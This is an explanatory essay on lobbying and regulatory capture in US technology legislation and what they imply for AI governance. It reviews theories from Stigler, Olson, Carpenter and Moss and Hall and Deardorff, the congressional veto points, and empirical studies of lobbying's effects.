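# Lobbying, regulatory capture and US technology law: why bills are weakened and what that implies for AI governance

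## What are lobbying and regulatory capture, and how does a US technology bill become law?

Lobbying is a paid or organised effort to influence what legislators and officials decide. Companies, unions, charities, universities and city governments all do it. In the United States, the First Amendment protects it as part of the right to petition the government. Regulatory capture is narrower. It happens when an industry causes the rules or regulators that govern it to serve the industry at the public's expense. Plenty of lobbying never leads to capture, and some of it improves the law.

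US technology bills often lose their strongest provisions or die before a vote, while the companies they would bind tell legislators that they welcome regulation. Many critics call this regulatory capture, which is one possible explanation. Others are partisan deadlock, constitutional limits on regulating speech, and honest disagreement about what a bill would do. Public lobbying records seldom show which explanation is correct.

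### What lobbyists must disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 regulates federal lobbyists. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken, written or electronic communication on a client's behalf to a covered official, such as a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a White House employee. Research and planning in support of such contacts also count as lobbying. But a person becomes a "lobbyist" only after making more than one contact for a client and spending at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying firm must register once it earns more than $3,500 from a client in a quarter, and a company with in-house lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

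From then on they file every quarter. Each filing lists the money earned or spent (rounded to the nearest $10,000), the subjects and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names. Firms must also list government posts that a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, so the filings partly record the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industries they oversaw.

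The filings omit most of what one would want to know about lobbying on a particular amendment. Filers need not name the officials they met, say which side they took or describe the change they wanted. A company that runs advertisements urging voters to call their representatives reports the cost of planning the campaign but not the cost of the media space. The Act does not cover lobbying of state legislatures. The 20 percent test also allows some firms to lobby without registering. In one example from the guidance, a lawyer spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while her colleague spends 25 percent and speaks to none. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so their firm need not register, however much the client pays.

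Two companies' lobbying totals may not measure the same thing, because companies can choose to report under tax-law definitions, which include state lobbying and appeals to the public.

Within these limits, the filings look fairly accurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a sample every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses on 94 percent of quarterly reports, but that about 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' past government jobs. Congressional officers made 12,391 referrals to federal prosecutors over unfiled reports for 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had complied in about 46 percent of those cases by December 2025. The Act does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered but never did.

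### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although the article never used that phrase. Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, though he allowed that an industry may have regulation "thrust upon it" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Carrigan and Coglianese explain his reasoning in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Businesses want to use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, price controls, curbs on substitute products and, above all, barriers that keep newcomers out.

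Stigler's evidence was thin. One of his two tests concerned state weight limits for trucks in the 1930s. Limits were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains, and Stigler attributed this to the railways' influence. But as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, short hauls may simply reflect a dense population, and a crowded state has good reasons to keep heavy trucks off the road.

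Later writers disagreed about how much the term "regulatory capture" should cover. The economist Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the field in *Regulatory Capture*, including work on revolving doors, lobbying through information and coercive pressure. He gave two definitions, which the law professor Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*. The broad one covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. The narrow one covers only regulated monopolies that manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition would count any charity's success in winning an amendment as capture, while the narrow one leaves out legislatures.

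Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offered the definition that is most useful for judging bills. Capture, for them, means that regulation, "in law or application", moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should show that:

1. there is a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one clear enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
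2. policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. the industry knowingly pursued the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that companies benefit from a rule doesn't prove that they captured the regulator, since a good rule can also benefit the companies it binds. Showing that they had a motive isn't enough either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president, advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss answer that it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome.

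Few cases meet the standard. Dal Bó called the empirical evidence "scarce" in 2006, and Moss and Carpenter still broadly agreed in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume. They describe one famous case, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. Later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep rivals out, but historical work for the volume found no sign that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations had little need to, because listeners and radio manufacturers also backed the decision.

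Stigler worried about industries acquiring regulation, whereas the worry about technology companies is mostly that they get rid of it. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture," in which firms make rules less stringent or less costly than would serve the public interest. They think it is now probably much more common than the kind Stigler described.

They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs and C the loss from capture. Capture is weak if the rule's remaining value, B − K − C, is above the level at which the rule is worth having, and strong if it is below. Suppose that level is zero, the benefits are 100 and the costs are 40. A loss of 20 from capture leaves a rule worth 40, which is still worth keeping. A loss of 70 leaves −10, so the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that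 strong capture is rare. Capture can be weak in this sense even when the industry lobbied hard, because the term refers only to the damage to the public. The distinction applies only to rules that exist. When lobbying kills a bill, the public loses whatever the bill would have been worth.

Regulatory capture is harder to identify in a bill than in an agency. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for an agency that drifts from its instructions, but a bill has no such statute to be compared with. Its first draft is a poor substitute, because sponsors make mistakes and often ask for more than they expect to get. Anyone who claims that an industry captured a bill therefore has to argue, on the merits, for what the bill should have contained.

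Intent can also be unclear. In *Cultural capture among regulators*, Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed 39 studies of officials who come to share an industry's outlook through social ties and common identities. They write that this is usually a bigger threat than bribery in established democracies. Such an official may sincerely believe that the industry is right. Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether firms set out to produce that belief and whether it harmed the public.

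### One clause, three histories

A hypothetical bill requires a video app to delete a child's location data within two days of a parent's request. In committee, legislators extend the deadline to thirty days.

The amendment might be a correction of a drafting mistake. A two-day deadline leaves a company no time to check who is asking, so a stranger could pose as a parent and wipe data that the police need to find a missing child. A company lobbyist points this out, a children's charity agrees, and the sponsor extends the deadline. The industry asked for the amendment and benefits from it, but it also makes the bill work better.

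Or the sponsor may think two days is workable but be two votes short. Two committee members who worry about small app makers in their districts will vote for the bill if the deadline is thirty days, and they accept larger fines in return. In this ordinary compromise, parents wait longer than the sponsor wanted but get a bill that can pass.

Now suppose the biggest companies already verify and delete within a day. They falsely tell the committee that they need thirty days, because four more weeks of data are worth money to advertisers. Their lobbyist gives the chair the wording, and the chair adopts it. The companies have knowingly moved the text away from the public interest, and if they do the same to clause after clause, it is capture.

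The amended text is the same each time, and so are the lobbying reports, which list a bill number, a subject, "House of Representatives" and a rounded sum. To tell the histories apart, a researcher needs emails, successive drafts, engineers who contradict their employer's testimony, or legislators willing to talk. Real amendments also come from mixed motives. For example, a company can find a genuine drafting error and propose a fix that changes much more than the error requires.

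### From bill to law

Congress has many veto points, stages at which one person or group can stop a bill. Any member can introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing or a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on it. If the chair does nothing, the bill usually dies without a vote or an explanation. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but this is uncommon. The chair often begins a markup by replacing the bill's whole text with a substitute, and a majority of the committee can still vote the result down.

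The next stage is the floor, where the full chamber votes. In the House, the majority party's leaders control the schedule and the Rules Committee, which normally decides which amendments members may offer. A bill the leaders do not want rarely gets a vote. A bill that reaches the floor usually needs only a simple majority to pass.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, which does much of its business by unanimous consent, so a single senator can block the quick route by objecting. The majority leader can still bring the bill up the slow way, but ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can use debate to block a bill that the other 59 support (a filibuster). The slow way also takes days of floor time, which a leader may decline to give even to a bill with well over 60 supporters. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote threshold through a procedure called reconciliation, but only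 for provisions that mainly concern spending or revenue.

Both chambers must then pass identical text, so each can stop the other's bill by ignoring it or insisting on changes. Finally, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

Opponents can stop a bill at any one of these points. That helps an industry that likes the law as it is, but it equally helps a minority party or a single senator with constitutional doubts. Carpenter and Moss count the filibuster, the two chambers and the presidential veto among the ordinary reasons why American policy stays the same, so a bill's failure in the Senate is weak evidence about who stopped it.

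The process in the states is similar but has fewer obstacles. All states but Nebraska have two chambers, and most have no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold. Many legislatures sit for only a few months, so delay can kill a bill. The governor can veto a bill, which lets one person block it unless the legislature overrides the veto, usually by a two-thirds or three-fifths vote.

In about half the states, citizens can bypass all of these people with a ballot initiative, collecting signatures to put a proposed law directly to the voters. The threat of an initiative can be enough to make a legislature act. According to Dickinson, California passed its 2018 consumer privacy law hurriedly to head off an initiative funded by a wealthy property developer, and lobbyists helped supply softer language. Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific statutes, treats the episode as a warning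 about capture. But he grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights, and he accuses nobody of bad faith, so the episode would be weak capture at most on Carpenter and Moss's scale.

### The provisions most often in dispute

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose California enacts the two-day deletion rule and Congress later enacts a thirty-day rule. If the federal law preempts state rules, parents in California are left with the weaker thirty-day rule, while parents in states with no rule gain one. If the federal law is a floor, a minimum that leaves states free to be stricter, California keeps its two-day rule and thirty days applies everywhere else. Companies object that a floor could leave them with fifty different rules, which is a real cost, especially for small firms. But preemption can erase strong state laws and put little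 in their place. Carpenter and Moss give the example of two federal banking regulators that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, overrode state mortgage laws for the institutions they supervised.

A private right of action lets injured people sue a company themselves. Without one, a parent whose request the app ignores can only complain to an agency or a state attorney general, who may have few lawyers and many complaints. Supporters like the provision because enforcement no longer depends on an agency's budget or goodwill. Companies fear class actions and weak claims that cost less to settle than to fight at trial. If legislators remove the provision, every duty in the bill stays in place but is less likely to be enforced.

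A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The deletion clause specifies exactly what a company must do and by when. A duty of care would also cover features the drafters didn't anticipate, such as a new one that shows strangers where a child is. But companies would face more uncertainty, because they learn what "reasonable" means partly from judges, after the harm has happened. Where the harm comes from what users read or watch, a company can also challenge the duty under the First Amendment, arguing that it pushes the company to suppress lawful speech.

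## How can lobbying weaken a bill that most voters support?

Suppose a bill would cost four firms $500 million each and give each of 150 million users a benefit worth $40. The public would gain $6 billion, the firms would lose $2 billion, and most voters would support the bill in polls. But only the firms would have a reason to hire lobbyists, because each user stands to gain just $40.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why people in a large group usually won't pay to advance an interest they share, even when they all agree about it. Each gets the benefit whether or not they contribute, and no single contribution makes a noticeable difference.

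Suppose a $20 million campaign moves the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and every dollar has the same effect. A firm that spends a dollar against the bill saves $2.50 on average, so it would profit from paying for the whole campaign even if the other three firms gave nothing. A user who gives a dollar to the campaign for the bill gets back $0.0000002 on average. Users could match the firm's campaign by giving 14 cents each, but each of them does better by leaving it to the others.

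Small groups organise much more easily than large ones. Olson cites figures on 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. A very large firm with a concern of its own is a "group of one" and needs no partners. Large groups sometimes organise, but usually because an organisation sells its members something besides lobbying. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and Olson regarded its political power as a by-product. Few users of a social network or a chatbot belong to a similar organisation.

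Olson wrote that single industries get tax loopholes and tariffs, but that business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation and social welfare laws. It failed, he argued, because on national questions business is just another large group and faces other organised ones. He also found his theory of little use for studying philanthropic groups, some of which lobby for consumer and safety laws. His argument is strongest for narrow, technical bills that bind a few companies, and a lot of technology legislation fits that description.

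### Why politicians would go along with it

Olson's argument explains who lobbies, but not why a politician who needs votes would side with four firms against 150 million users.

Stigler answered that elections convey voters' strong preferences but not their weak ones. Voters choose between whole parties every few years and can't vote on a single clause, so they have little reason to study one. Supporting the bill in the example wins a legislator few votes, because hardly anyone will choose a candidate on the basis of $40, but it may lead the firms to fund a challenger. In Stigler's account, politicians supply regulation to groups that provide the two things a party needs, votes and resources, including campaign contributions, fundraising work and jobs for party workers. Organised opponents increase the votes and resources needed to obtain a law, and so "weaken, delay, or prevent" it.

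Stigler tested this on occupational licensing, which keeps out competitors and so raises the cost of hiring. He expected businesses to resist licensing because they have the motive and the means, and people in licensed occupations did work for businesses less often than people in unlicensed ones. But his comparison of when states began licensing was weak, and more than half of its estimates were statistically insignificant.

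Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, thinks Stigler was right about how regulation operates but often wrong about how it begins. Peltzman wrote in ProMarket (2021) that industries mostly resist new regulation, as they resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. Once a law exists, they play a prominent part in shaping what the regulator does. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes him calling Stigler's 1971 account of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative". In later theories, politicians weigh several organised groups against one another, and an industry gets only part of what it wants.

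The affected industries fought the laws of the 1970s and lost, so concentrated interests do not always prevail.

### Free help for busy allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, and political action committees give most of their money to those same legislators. This pattern doesn't fit well with Stigler's account, which makes lobbying sound like a purchase, because someone buying votes would go to undecided legislators.

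Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, base their explanation on legislators' shortage of time. A member of Congress cares about many subjects and has to work to influence any of them, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist can give an allied office policy analysis, political intelligence (such as who will vote which way) and labour, including writing speeches and draft amendments. This help lets the ally get more done without changing the ally's opinions.

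An office might spend 10 of its 40 hours a week on an AI bill and 30 on everything else. A lobbyist then writes a speech that saves the office eight hours. If its priorities haven't changed, the office will put only about two of those hours into the bill and six into other subjects. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. They think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because the office has to put in its own time to use the help. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office spends on the bill, 10 hours of staff time produce 20 hours of work. The office may then move more staff onto the bill, since an hour spent on it now achieves twice as much, and leave less time for other subjects.

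Lobbying can weaken a popular bill without changing anyone's mind, by helping the legislators who already oppose it. For example, a committee might have fifteen lukewarm supporters and five committed opponents. Firms supply the opponents with amendments, cost estimates and speeches, while nobody helps the supporters. The opponents then write most of the proposed changes, and the supporters, busy with other work, accept many of them. A study of members' votes could miss this influence.

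The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig considers the process corrupt even though nobody takes a bribe. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators arrive with several causes and gradually focus on the ones that moneyed interests also support, because they can get help with those.

Hall and Deardorff are less pessimistic, because public interest groups can subsidise their allies too. Legislators welcome this help even when the groups have no campaign money to give, because the groups often have a reputation for reliable research. Under this theory, companies have an advantage only because they can afford to provide more help. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

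### Facts that only the company has

In the example, only the four firms know what the bill would cost them. If they tell a committee that it would cost them $2 billion each, the bill appears to cost $8 billion and bring only $6 billion in benefits. A conscientious legislator who believes them ought to vote against it.

Lobbyists can present information selectively, which is safer than lying because a lobbyist caught lying may permanently lose legislators' trust. A company can share its highest internal estimate and keep the others private, or shift the argument to topics where it has more data. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared the experience to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Dickinson lists this information gap, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the reasons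 AI is especially prone to capture.

Hall and Deardorff point out that a legislator deciding how to vote hears from colleagues, party whips, committee staff and constituents as well as from lobbyists. Those people can say whether a bill is popular or whether the party supports it, but not how long a developer needs to test a model.

### Jobs and threats to leave

A company that hires a former congressional aide gets someone who knows how the office works and whom to call. The prospect of such a job may also make officials more lenient with companies before they leave government. It could instead make them stricter, because an official who writes a complicated rule becomes valuable to every company that must comply with it. One think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after".

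Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings on AI policy. The aide's move may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in AI and might have had two seats anyway. The interviewees disagreed about whether the revolving door was already a major issue in AI policy.

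Companies can also threaten to leave a state. If a company moved its headquarters, the state would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the company often would still be subject to the law, because a state can regulate products sold to its residents from elsewhere. Withdrawing the product would free the company from the law, but it would lose its customers there. A firm that earns $3 billion in a state would be foolish to leave to avoid a $500 million cost. But legislators may not know what the firm earns there, and a governor who dismisses the threat and turns out to be wrong will take the blame. Small states have more to fear, since a company gives up less by leaving them.

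In Congress, the corresponding argument is that regulation will make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly use this argument with policymakers. Companies may believe it, and it may even be correct for some rules, but legislators cannot easily test it.

### The advantage of wanting nothing to happen

If a bill has to get past six veto points and has an independent 80 percent chance of surviving each, its chance of becoming law is about 26 percent. Opponents who cut its chance at a single committee to 40 percent lower the overall chance to 13 percent, while supporters who guarantee its passage through that committee raise the overall chance only to 33 percent.

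Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to concentrate on allies who can do the most with their help, such as committee chairs and majority party leaders. A chair can block a popular bill without voting against it by never scheduling a hearing. The same power weakens the bills that survive. A sponsor who needs a hearing may agree to drop the bill's private right of action, and the bill then passes with its name and most of its support intact.

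Peltzman saw lobbying stop a reform before Congress had received a bill. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's economic advisers on a plan to let trucks and railways compete more freely. The truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard against it. The shippers who would have paid less barely lobbied, as Olson would have predicted. The railways barely lobbied either, which is harder for Olson's theory to explain, since there were few of them and they stood to gain a lot. Peltzman's explanation is that organised groups adapt to existing rules and distrust new ones. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, then called everyone to the White House and told them that the lobbying had frightened his members, who didn't want to face a difficult vote. The administration dropped the plan.

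Ford revived it as president in 1975, and within five years every item on the 1971 list was law. The truckers still objected, but inflation had made falling freight prices politically attractive, and the government was losing billions of dollars on a bankrupt railway it had taken over. The lobbying had delayed the changes by several years, which benefited the truckers.

### Which channels matter in AI policy?

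Wei and colleagues assembled many of these mechanisms into a framework for AI. They define capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they don't explicitly require that the industry intended the outcome.

They group outcomes into the content of policy, its enforcement and the design of regulatory institutions. Their interviewees worried mostly about content, fearing that the United States would pass no AI law, a weak one, or one that served some goals at the expense of others. Their examples included an exemption for particular companies, duties for businesses that use a model but not for its developer, and reliance on self-regulation. Some also feared lax enforcement, and one noted that technology companies had broken some existing rules for up to ten years because enforcers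 didn't understand what was happening. None thought that companies were trying to redesign the regulators at the time.

Only three interviewees discussed the classic fear that big companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. One of them, an economist, dismissed it, arguing that training runs costing a billion dollars already keep most competitors out.

The researchers separate direct influence on officials from influence through universities, the media, private auditors and the public. The interviewees most often named these channels:

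| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning about China; promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories, supplying computing power, promoting sympathetic scholars |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data; publicising flattering uses of AI |
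| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events |

Agenda-setting happens earliest, which may be why it ranked first. If everyone accepts that the question is how to improve companies' voluntary safety policies, a company never has to argue against a licensing system or a duty of care. Companies can also influence universities subtly. The former congressional staffer said that companies support academics who sincerely agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". This is the same kind of subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, but it goes to professors instead of legislators.

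Interviews are a sensible way to study this, because most influence happens in private and lobbying reports omit it, while people who attended the dinners can describe them. But the table only counts the interviews in which people treated a channel as important. It doesn't measure how often companies used that channel or whether it changed a law. The researchers showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They chose people for their expertise and availability, and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Only two interviewees were current or former congressional staff. Several interviewees may have based their answers on the same articles about Big Tech.

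The interviews also date from January and February 2024, before the United States had any rules to enforce on general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured then, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was.

### Don't legislators need the industry's help?

Legislatures would write worse laws if they refused to listen to companies. In the hypothetical case of the deletion bill, a company lobbyist noticed that a two-day deadline would let strangers erase evidence. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where officials often lack technical expertise.

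Lobbyists provide expertise and advocacy together. The former staffer described a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave the committee useful information mixed with points that suited the company. Staff who know the subject can separate the two, and staff who don't can at least compare the testimony with another informed witness's. On this view, the problem is a lack of competing sources, and excluding the industry would leave Congress with even fewer.

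In public comments on federal AI policy, universities, governments and civil society groups give agencies an alternative to evidence from businesses. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, at least through public comments.

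The study by Tran and colleagues is less reassuring about bills than about agency rules. Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, and the agency must consider the comments, whereas a congressional aide can meet a company's lobbyist and nobody else. The study also counted citations, so it measured only who supplied published knowledge. Much of what a legislator needs to know about an AI bill is unpublished, including the results of the developer's own tests and the cost of compliance, and a university that can cite many papers on a model's risks may not know either.

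## How strong is the evidence that lobbying changes laws?

There is good evidence that political donations help people get meetings with congressional offices, and that lobbyists earn more while a former boss serves in the Senate. The evidence that lobbying changes laws is much weaker, partly because researchers can rarely tell what would have happened to a bill if nobody had lobbied on it. The average effect may also be small.

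### Why cause is hard to show

Suppose lobbying against a bill always cuts its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. Firms ignore 100 bills that each have a 10 percent chance of passing, and lobby against another 100 that would otherwise each have a 60 percent chance. About 10 of the ignored bills pass, and about 40 of the opposed ones. A researcher who only compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that industry opposition makes a bill four times as likely to pass.

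Correlations between contributions and access can overstate or understate the effect of money. Companies give to legislators who already agree with them, and legislators like to meet people they agree with, so donors would get more meetings even if no legislator cared about the money. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, describe this problem and a subtler one that can hide a real effect. A donor who gives to a few legislators may get better treatment from all of them, because the others hope to receive the next cheque. Comparing the legislators who got money with those who didn't would then show no effect. Kalla and Broockman liken this to police concluding that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. They also cite a survey of campaign finance research in which more than 75 percent of the work was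 inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions.

Successful opposition also leaves little to observe. If a firm persuades a committee chair not to schedule a hearing, the bill dies in the same way as thousands of bills that nobody lobbied against. A sponsor who expects a fight may also leave out a private right of action before introducing the bill. A study of amendments would miss that change because it was made before the first public draft.

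### Does the richer side win?

A lot of writing about lobbying starts from famous fights, which are unusual. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) sought a representative sample of issues. They picked organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the most active the most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue to reach them. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

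Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy had not changed on about six in ten issues by the end of their study. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of the 64 issues that allowed a comparison, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent. If money bought influence, they write, the side with more of it should win about 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent.

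*Lobbying and Policy Change* found that the richer side won 52 percent of the time, based on a sample of 64 issues. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 64 percent, which rules out an 80/20 split but not a 60/40 one. Gilens and Page (2014) report in *Testing Theories of American Politics* that the book's more detailed statistical models did find a modest tendency for the better-resourced side to win. According to the book's published description, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

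These numbers may understate how much money matters, for several reasons. One is that rich groups often work with poor ones. Telephone companies paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone service, but recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to represent it in public. The campaign failed. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so when rich and poor groups are on the same side, an organisation's own wealth can't predict much about whether it wins.

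Lobbying also provokes more lobbying. When Congress debated permanent normal trade relations with China, opponents had the House Democrats' whole whip operation, while supporters had the White House, three former presidents and much of big business. Each side's effort may have mattered a lot, even though much of it cancelled out.

The law in force when the study began may already have reflected earlier lobbying. An industry that won a favourable law twenty years ago now only has to defend it, and may need to spend very little. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves note that a weak link between money and policy change does not show that existing policy is unbiased.

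In one of their interviews, a lobbyist complained that an ally in Congress had voted as the lobbyist wanted on a bill but had refused to "twist arms" because the ally wanted campaign money from business, especially the high-tech industry. A study that looked only at votes would miss any such influence.

Gilens and Page took a much larger sample, and measured which side interest groups were on instead of what they spent. They collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. Their list of interest groups came from *Fortune* magazine's rankings of the most powerful lobbies, plus ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. For each proposed change they calculated:

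ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and O is the number opposed, with each group that has a mild preference counted as half. The logarithms make a second ally count for more than an eleventh ally.

The model estimated that a change had a 16 percent chance of adoption when five groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47 percent chance when the groups were strongly favourable. The views of affluent people, at the 90th percentile of income, also had a large estimated effect, while those of people with average incomes had almost none. Several newspapers reported the findings as showing that the United States was an oligarchy.

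Bashir (2015) reanalysed the data and found that the method could not support so strong a claim about average citizens. Their opinions and those of the affluent are highly correlated (0.78, even after a correction for survey error), which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence in a regression. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent, and in more than 20 percent of the trials the method still estimated their influence as essentially zero. In the real data, the two groups were on opposite sides of 185 questions, and average citizens got their preferred outcome on 47 percent of them.

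This criticism weakens the finding about interest groups less, because their positions had almost no correlation with public opinion and the model could separate their effects. However, the index records only which side a group took, and a group may oppose a change that Congress was never going to make. All the measures together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Business groups seemed to have more influence than mass-membership groups such as unions, but mainly because there were more of them on each issue. Bashir notes that their greater number partly reflects the decision to add industries to the magazine's list.

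The sample may also understate what lobbyists can do, because pollsters ask about prominent issues. A group may find it easier to get its way on a narrow question with no organised opponents, as Gilens and Page acknowledge, and most clauses in a technology bill are questions of this kind.

### Small effects can still be worth buying

A firm can profit from lobbying even if it changes a bill's chances only slightly. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how much lobbying affected energy policies in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Kang tracked 538 policies through 445 bills, because a policy can become law even if the bill that contained it fails. One energy bill failed, but its tax credit for solar power became law as part of the rescue of the financial industry. Of the 440 bills that failed, 87 contained a policy that Congress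 later enacted, so judging lobbying only by what happened to a bill can be misleading.

Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies. Kang estimates that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of 0.05 percentage points, and at most 0.4 points. Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent, depending on the industry.

The returns are high because so much money is at stake. Suppose a policy would cost the coal industry $800 million. Cutting the policy's chance of enactment by a tenth of a percentage point saves the industry $800,000 on average. If the lobbying costs $300,000, the industry comes out $500,000 ahead, a return of 167 percent, although the policy is almost as likely to be enacted as before.

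Lobbying against a policy looked far more effective than lobbying for one. By Kang's estimate, spending $3 million against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass would lower its chance by about 1.2 percentage points, while spending the same amount in support of a policy that had no chance would raise it by 0.05 points. The first figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gap between the two also disappeared when Kang used a different formula to relate spending to enactment. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* offers some independent support for the gap. It describes research on a 2009 climate bill which found that lobbying was significantly more effective when it came from firms that stood to lose money.

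The estimated returns also depend on the assumption that each industry spends on a policy until another dollar would bring in only a dollar. Kang needed this assumption to infer spending on each policy, because lobbying reports don't divide a company's spending among policies. If firms waste money on lobbying, or spend less than they profitably could, the estimates are wrong. And because the model applies the same formula to every policy, it might miss a few cases in which lobbying was decisive.

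Two other limits matter more for technology bills. First, the study takes the list of policies as given, so it cannot detect lobbying that keeps a proposal out of Congress. Kang warns against concluding that a ban on lobbying would leave policy more or less unchanged. Second, Kang grouped versions of a proposal together if they affected the industry in the same direction. One-year and three-year extensions of a tax credit would count as the same policy, so a lobbyist who got the three years reduced to one would appear to have achieved nothing.

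### What connections and donations buy

Researchers have found clearer effects at earlier stages, where they can compare lobbyists or donors who differ in only one important way. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied former congressional aides who had joined lobbying firms. When the senator an aide had worked for left office, the aide's lobbying revenue fell by 24 percent. For the median former aide, the drop was about $182,000 a year, counting the full value of every contract the aide worked on.

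The timing makes a coincidence unlikely. The lobbyists' revenue was steady before the senator left the Senate, fell within six months and was still about 20 percent lower three years later. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared them with former aides from the same party and chamber who had not lost a connection, so a change in the party's fortunes can't explain the drop. Lobbyists lost more when the senator had sat on a powerful committee, with losses of 36 percent for the Finance Committee and 31 percent for Appropriations. The sample was fairly small, as Senate departures affected only 88 lobbyists. Departures from the House had no clear effect on average, although former aides to members of its tax-writing committee lost 35 percent.

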